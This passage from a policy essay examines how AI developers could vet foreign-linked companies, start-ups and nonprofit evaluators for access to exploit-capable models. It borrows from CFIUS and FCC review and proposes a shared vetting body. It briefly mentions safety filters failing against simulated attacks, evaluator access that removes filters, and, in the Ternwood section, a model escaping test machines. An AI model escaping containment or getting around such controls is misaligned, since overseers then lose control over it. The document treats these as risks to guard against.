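| White House list | Probably a developer's proposal | Developers and officials, in unclear proportions | Unpublished | Unpublished | None known | None |
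| June export order | Officials' concern about two models | The Commerce Secretary | Nothing | Immediate | A license for every foreign person, later with exempt employers | A lawsuit, but no known ruling |
| CFIUS | A foreign investment in a US business | The committee, though only the President can block a deal | Owners, a fund's investors if asked, rights that come with the deal | 30 days for a short filing, up to 120 for a full one | Mitigation agreement | On procedure only |
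| Team Telecom | A license application, or a vote to reopen a license | The FCC, on the committee's advice | Owners of 10 percent or more, foreign relationships, finances, who can reach records | 120 days, plus up to 90 more | Letter of agreement | In court |
| FCC laboratory rule | A laboratory seeks or holds FCC recognition | The FCC | Owners of 5 percent or more, once that requirement takes effect | 157 days in the Ningbo case | None, since a laboratory passes or fails | A written reply before the decision |

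Quick screening methods reveal little about an applicant's owners, since a thorough check takes months. The June order took effect at once because Commerce did not investigate individual users. CFIUS might find the investor behind a Luxembourg holding company, but the model could already be on general sale by then.

A reviewer can avoid some of this delay by studying an organization before there is a model to share, much as CFIUS plans to do with its Known Investor Program. This should save a developer more time than it saves CFIUS, because everyone who applies for a given tier wants the same model. Suppose 200 organizations apply and the developer releases four models a year. Reviewing every combination would take 800 reviews, while reviewing each organization and each model once would take 204, plus a short check that no organization was requesting more dangerous access than its review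 had covered. Larkfield could go through its review in March and start work within days of a model arriving in September.

### What carries over

Tracing ownership through funds to the real owners carries over almost unchanged. If Millrace, the security firm with a foreign parent, had to list everyone who held 5 percent or more through any number of layers, it would have to name the investor at the top. The FCC's rule that a controlling stake counts as 100 percent would stop the investor from reducing its calculated stake by adding more holding companies. Judging by the FCC's cost estimate for laboratories, a company that wants to write exploits could easily afford to compile the list. Individuals who apply for the milder tiers have no owners to disclose.

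CFIUS also looks at what information an investor can see, and this check may be even more useful for model access. A developer could ask Larkfield for a list of everyone who would see the findings, including directors, lenders, insurers and outside testers. For many applicants, the developer would learn more from that list than from the share register.

A reviewer who weighs the threat against the consequences can approve an applicant with a worrying owner if the applicant requests only limited access. Anthropic's filters stopped most simulated attacks under Defense Access but none under Red Team Access, so a reviewer might approve Millrace for Defense Access but not Red Team Access, even though its investor is the same in both cases.

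Written conditions should work better for models than they have for telecommunications. Marlink's manual screening missed many foreign employees, but a developer runs the model on its own servers, so it can refuse a login from a thirteenth employee when the agreement allows twelve. CFIUS's requirement that it be able to verify conditions is a good test here too. An auditor can check whether findings stay on one server that only twelve people can access, whereas a promise to "handle findings responsibly" is too vague to verify.

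Review after approval also carries over. A partner should have to report a new owner, as a classified contractor does, and the developer should be able to reopen the decision, as Team Telecom can. A new model is another reason to review the partner again. If Anthropic approved Millrace for a model that could find simple flaws, that approval should not automatically extend to a successor that could break into a power grid.

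### Where the older systems fail

*AI Foundation Models and National Security*, a 2025 law journal article, describes US powers to restrict foreign investment in American AI companies and the export of AI systems. CFIUS, which reviews foreign investment, has no power over a service contract. It might be able to review a foreign carrier's purchase of shares in Anthropic, but a subscription to Mythos gives the carrier no ownership stake. Export law is closer to covering a subscription, though it is doubtful that it applies to a model on American servers. According to the Harvard Law Review essay on the June order, a Biden-era rule would have created an export category for model weights, but Commerce rescinded it in May 2025.

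For now, the developer has to apply these tests through its own contracts. A company can ask whatever it likes and needs no statute to turn an applicant away, but it can't compel a bank to hand over records. A rejected applicant also has even weaker grounds to challenge the decision than Ralls did, because Ralls owned its wind farms.

The CFIUS timeline doesn't fit model access either. Officials could vet partners during the government's own 30 days with a covered model, but an initial CFIUS review alone takes up to 45 days. An organization that started one on the first day of the GPT-5.6 preview would probably still have been waiting when everyone else got the model twelve days later.

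Ownership tests also reveal little about organizations that nobody owns. Suppose a university laboratory has no shareholders, but a foreign company funds a third of its work and has a contractual right to see results before publication. A share register would not show this. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, on the other hand, would fail any limit on foreign ownership that made no exception for allies. The CFIUS control test is more useful for such organizations than an ownership percentage because it is based on who can make the important decisions and appoint the people in charge.

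The ownership checks don't measure skill or independence from the developer. The FCC leaves judging skill to separate accreditation bodies, and CFIUS would have no reason to ask whether Larkfield's two engineers can repair three hundred flaws. An American evaluator that got all its income from OpenAI would pass every check, even though it would be a poor choice to test OpenAI's models.

### What a developer can't take back

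A developer can close an account in seconds, which no older system can match. China Telecom Americas, for example, had 60 days to end its services. But closing an account doesn't take back what the partner has already learned, whereas a forced sale does take the business away from its owner. After losing its account, Larkfield would still have its file of three hundred flaws, and its engineers would remember how the model had found them.

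A contract can require Larkfield to destroy its file of flaws, but nobody can prove that no copy survives. Repairing the flaws is more reliable, because a thief gains almost nothing from reading about a flaw once Larkfield has patched it and its customers have installed the patch. The agreement could therefore require Larkfield to pause new searches whenever it has more than, say, 50 serious flaws waiting for a fix. A company that finds flaws faster than it can repair them would object to this limit, but it would also be building up the most dangerous file.

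The same reasoning favors starting new partners on a small part of their code. If Larkfield turned out to be careless, it would have a list of flaws in only one of its products.

### Three applicants and five steps

The next three applicants are invented. A reviewer would take each of them through the same steps:

1. Choose the least dangerous form of access that would do the job.
2. Find out who could give the applicant orders or get hold of its findings.
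3. Judge what those people could do with the model or the findings.
4. Write conditions that someone can check.
5. Decide in advance what would end access.

### A foreign carrier with business in China

Orrin Telecom is a listed carrier in an allied country. A conglomerate owns 38 percent of it and appoints five of its nine directors. Another company in the group makes batteries in Tianjin, and China provides a fifth of the group's revenue. A Chinese asset manager holds 4 percent of Orrin's shares. Orrin wants to search its network software for vulnerabilities, so it needs a defensive tier or a scanning product and doesn't need to write exploits.

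An official could describe any of these facts as "ties to China", as officials did with the South Korean carrier in June. The asset manager matters least, as long as its shares carry no special rights. The battery factory is more serious, because Chinese officials could threaten to close it unless the parent got them something from Orrin. So the reviewer needs to know what the parent can get from Orrin.

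Suppose the group's IT company runs Orrin's email and servers, and 60 of its engineers work in Dalian. Those engineers could read Orrin's findings without asking anyone, and the Chinese law on reporting vulnerabilities might oblige them to report the flaws within 48 hours. This is the most dangerous of Orrin's ties to China. The reviewer would find it by asking who administers the servers, but could miss it if the questions covered only shareholders.

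The reviewer would probably find Chinese influence but no Chinese control, and approve Orrin on these conditions:

- Only 25 named employees use the model, from two offices in Orrin's home country.
- They keep the findings on a server that the group's IT company can't reach.
- The developer keeps logs of their use, and Orrin logs everyone who opens the findings.
- The parent's directors hear how many flaws Orrin has found and fixed, but get no technical details.
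- Any outside testing firm applies in its own name.
- Orrin gives notice before a planned change of control, and within 30 days of learning that a new shareholder has passed 5 percent.

A login from a third country should suspend that account while someone checks whether an employee took a laptop on vacation. Orrin should lose access if it secretly lets the Dalian engineers back in. A new review would be needed if a Chinese investor gained the right to appoint a director, but not if the battery factory had a good year.

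If Orrin refused to move the findings off the group's servers, the developer should reject its application and say why. The reason would come from Orrin's own answers, so explaining it wouldn't expose an intelligence source, and Orrin could fix the problem and apply again.

### A start-up with a sovereign investor

Sablefin, a start-up with 30 employees in Denver, tests factory equipment by attacking it. It wants a model that writes exploits, so the milder access tiers would not be enough. A sovereign wealth fund, which invests a foreign state's money, owns 6 percent of Sablefin and has a board observer seat. The sovereign fund also supplied 30 percent of the money in a venture fund that owns 20 percent of Sablefin.

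Multiplying the venture stakes gives the sovereign fund another 6 percent, for a total of 12. If the sovereign fund could dismiss the venture fund's manager at will, the reviewer should count the whole 20 percent, for a total of 26. The reviewer needs the venture fund's partnership agreement to choose between these figures. The reviewer also needs Sablefin's agreements with its investors, and should ask whether CFIUS cleared the sovereign fund's purchase. Clearance would be only partly reassuring, because CFIUS would have judged what the fund could learn from Sablefin before Sablefin had the model.

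The reviewer should also ask how long Sablefin's money will last. If the company has seven months of cash and hopes the sovereign fund will lead its next investment round, the founders will find it very hard to refuse the fund anything. Investors normally examine a company's product before investing, and a working exploit for a common factory controller would make an impressive demonstration.

Suppose the state behind the fund is friendly to Washington but also cooperates closely with Beijing. The threat is moderate and the consequences could be severe, so Sablefin probably shouldn't get this tier while the observer sits in on discussions of Sablefin's findings. The remedy could resemble the board resolution that keeps a minority owner of a classified contractor away from secrets. The observer would leave the room for those discussions, and Sablefin would keep exploits and unpatched flaws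 out of the material it shows investors.

Eight named engineers could then use the model from the Denver office, on company machines and with full logging. They would need written permission from the owner of any equipment they attacked. Subcontractors would get no access. Sablefin would give ten working days' notice before signing terms that granted an investor a 5 percent stake, a board or observer seat, or a right to technical information.

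The reviewer would have to answer within those ten days. If the reviewer took three months to study the new terms, Sablefin could run out of money because of a rule meant to protect it from depending on the wrong investor.

Sablefin would lose access if it showed an exploit to an investor, concealed new investor rights or attacked equipment without permission. It would also lose access if someone bought the company, and the buyer would have to submit its own application.

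### A nonprofit evaluator with foreign donors

The Ternwood Institute has 14 employees in Boston and tests whether models can help attack power grids. A Swiss foundation provides 40 percent of its $5 million annual budget, an allied government's research agency provides 15 percent, and anonymous donors provide 10 percent through an intermediary. American foundations provide the rest. Nobody owns Ternwood, so an ownership check would not reveal these funders.

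The reviewer needs to know who appoints Ternwood's directors and whether any donor can cancel a grant at will, choose projects or read drafts. It should ask Ternwood to name its anonymous donors in confidence. A promise not to spend their money on this evaluation would prove little, since their money would free up other funds for it. The reviewer also needs to know what payments and free computing Ternwood receives from developers, and what shares its staff own in them.

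Someone also has to test Ternwood's skill. A developer could give it two older models, one with a known dangerous ability and one without, and see whether it can tell which is which. This would take perhaps a week and provide better evidence than a list of staff qualifications.

Even a basic evaluation would give Ternwood access to a dangerous model. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for outside evaluators, and the lowest already includes a helpful-only version of the model and the ability to turn off the filters on questions and answers. They consider this level suitable for minor updates or low-risk models, so testing a powerful new model would require more access. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access. Ternwood should get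 that ability only if its tests require it.

If the board is independent and the anonymous donors turn out to be harmless, Ternwood will probably be approved. The Swiss foundation would still have some influence, because losing its $2 million a year would be a disaster for Ternwood. The agreement should therefore bar donors from seeing drafts or choosing what gets published.

Nine named testers would work in one locked room, on machines that a security firm had already tried to break out of. Ternwood would keep the logs itself, and only a third party could open them. Ternwood would need approval for its cloud provider, and it would report any change to its board and any new donor providing more than 5 percent of its budget. Its logins would expire the day the evaluation ended.

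Ternwood would lose access if it hid a donor's influence or failed to report that a model had escaped the test machines, but it should not lose access over an unfavorable report. The developer could suspend Ternwood immediately for a security reason, but a third party would have to confirm that reason before the suspension became permanent, because the developer might use security as an excuse to retaliate for an unfavorable report.

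### Proposals for choosing partners

The fullest published criteria appear in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which came out ten months before Project Glasswing. It proposes "differential access", shaping access to AI so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to medium-risk ones, and restrict the most dangerous to a select few.

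*Asymmetry by Design* ranks defenders by how much depends on them and by how safely and effectively they could use the model. Those that score high on both include Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and CrowdStrike, all of which became Glasswing launch partners. Larkfield belongs to a second group, whose work is critical but whose security is immature. Both groups take priority over skilled researchers whose own systems matter less.

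This is better than ranking applicants by how many people use their software, but it works poorly for companies like Larkfield. *Asymmetry by Design* also strongly recommends giving advanced access only to defenders with a basic level of security, and a company that keeps its passwords in a shared spreadsheet probably wouldn't qualify. In one of the paper's four sample schemes, a very small group would operate the powerful model and attack other organizations' systems at their request, so Larkfield could get the findings without an account. OpenAI's managed services work in a similar way.

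*Asymmetry by Design* lists ownership, suppliers and ties to adversary countries as optional criteria. It sets no thresholds for them, so a reviewer using it would know to look at Orrin's Chinese business but not what to conclude from it.

Hurel and colleagues are more useful on the conditions of access. Drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, they match seven kinds of access to the security risks each creates. Their recommended controls include logins that expire automatically, a security assessment before access begins, searches for dormant accounts, and a duty to report dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours. They also call for "third-party vetting," but their list of controls doesn't explain what the vetting should examine. Google supported the project and has an interest in how much access evaluators get, but the controls put duties on developers as well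 as evaluators.

A memo by Mingyan Liu, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), deals directly with the White House list. It wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, to publish criteria after a period of public comment. An organization might have to show that:

- it contributes to critical infrastructure and has a specific use for the model
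- it can protect its access
- the security benefit to the public matches the commercial advantage it gains
- it accepts responsibility for overseeing and logging its use

The memo cites the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a government-industry partnership that CISA set up in 2021 without clear rules for membership. Its first members were mostly the largest cloud and security companies, and CISA's advisers later told it to explain how others could join. The White House list could easily end up made up mostly of the largest companies too. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that writing the criteria would cost $2.5 million and maintaining them less than $1 million a year, which is very little for a system for deciding who gets such models first.

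Most of these criteria would work for nonprofits and universities, because they concern what an organization does. But none mentions foreign owners or lenders, so Millrace might qualify. Comparing public benefit with commercial advantage would also be hard. If a cloud provider fixed 500 flaws and gained $200 million in new business, it's unclear how an official would weigh one against the other. It would be easier to ask what the public would lose if the provider had to wait for general release.

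*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) similarly bases access to the most capable systems on legitimate need and responsibility, with identity checks, logging and revocation. It adds that some systems may be too dangerous for anyone to build or deploy. Even perfect vetting of partners would not make such a system safe.

### A shared vetting body

Larkfield has to apply to Anthropic and OpenAI separately, and government officials may also have a say. A shared body could check Larkfield's owners, security and ability to repair flaws just once, and every developer could use the result.

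FedRAMP, the federal government's program for approving cloud services, offers a possible design. Independent assessors examine a service, and government officials then decide whether to accept the risk. The Federation of American Scientists wants a similar division for testing models, with federally funded research centers doing the technical work and the NSA making the final decision. The same division would suit the vetting of partners. Assessors could spend a month on Larkfield's security and finances without needing secret intelligence. An agency could then check the owners' names against its files and return an objection or no objection.

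*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes that Congress create an agency to review the security risks of frontier models. The agency would have proportionate remedies for emergencies, safeguards against capture by industry, and a path to mutual recognition with allies. Rasser's response to critics who might expect industry or politicians to capture the agency is that the June shutdown already let one company's unverified claims decide a public matter. This is a fair point about June, but companies would always be able to lobby a permanent agency.

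The proposal mainly concerns models, but an agency with a legal mandate could also vet partners, and a rejected applicant could sue it. Mutual recognition would especially help Orrin and the UK AI Security Institute. If the US and Orrin's home country accepted each other's security checks, American officials could focus on the Dalian engineers and leave the rest to a government that knows Orrin well.

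RUSI contrasts the White House's unpublished criteria with the European Union's AI Office, whose power to demand access to models rests on published law. It also argues that a shared standard would help developers resist political pressure, because officials would have to challenge an agreed rule instead of pressuring one company at a time. A standard would also help partners, since OpenAI could more easily keep Larkfield on a list if Larkfield had passed a test that officials had agreed to in advance.

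Developers could start such a body themselves, but they would probably need some outside pressure to keep its standards high. The research organization RAND looked at compliance rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries for lessons on securing AI developers. The oversight bodies in those industries concluded that market forces alone were not enough. A body funded by developers would have a reason to pass their best customers, so assessors should get the same fee whether an applicant passes or fails, and developers shouldn't choose who assesses whom.

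Auditors would need vetting as well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) calls for outsiders to verify developers' safety and security claims through deep access to non-public information. An auditor with that access to several developers would be an attractive target for a foreign government. But a developer shouldn't be able to use security vetting to keep an auditor out.

The most serious drawback of a shared body is that one mistake could spread to every developer. If Anthropic wrongly rejects Larkfield today, Larkfield can still try OpenAI, but if a shared body confused Larkfield's Delaware fund with another of the same name, every developer would turn Larkfield away. The body would therefore need a stronger appeal process than any developer has now. It should give reasons by default, and a reviewer with a security clearance who had no part in the original decision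 should be able to read the whole file, including the intelligence, within a few weeks. Each developer could still refuse an applicant the body had approved, but would have to give its own reason.
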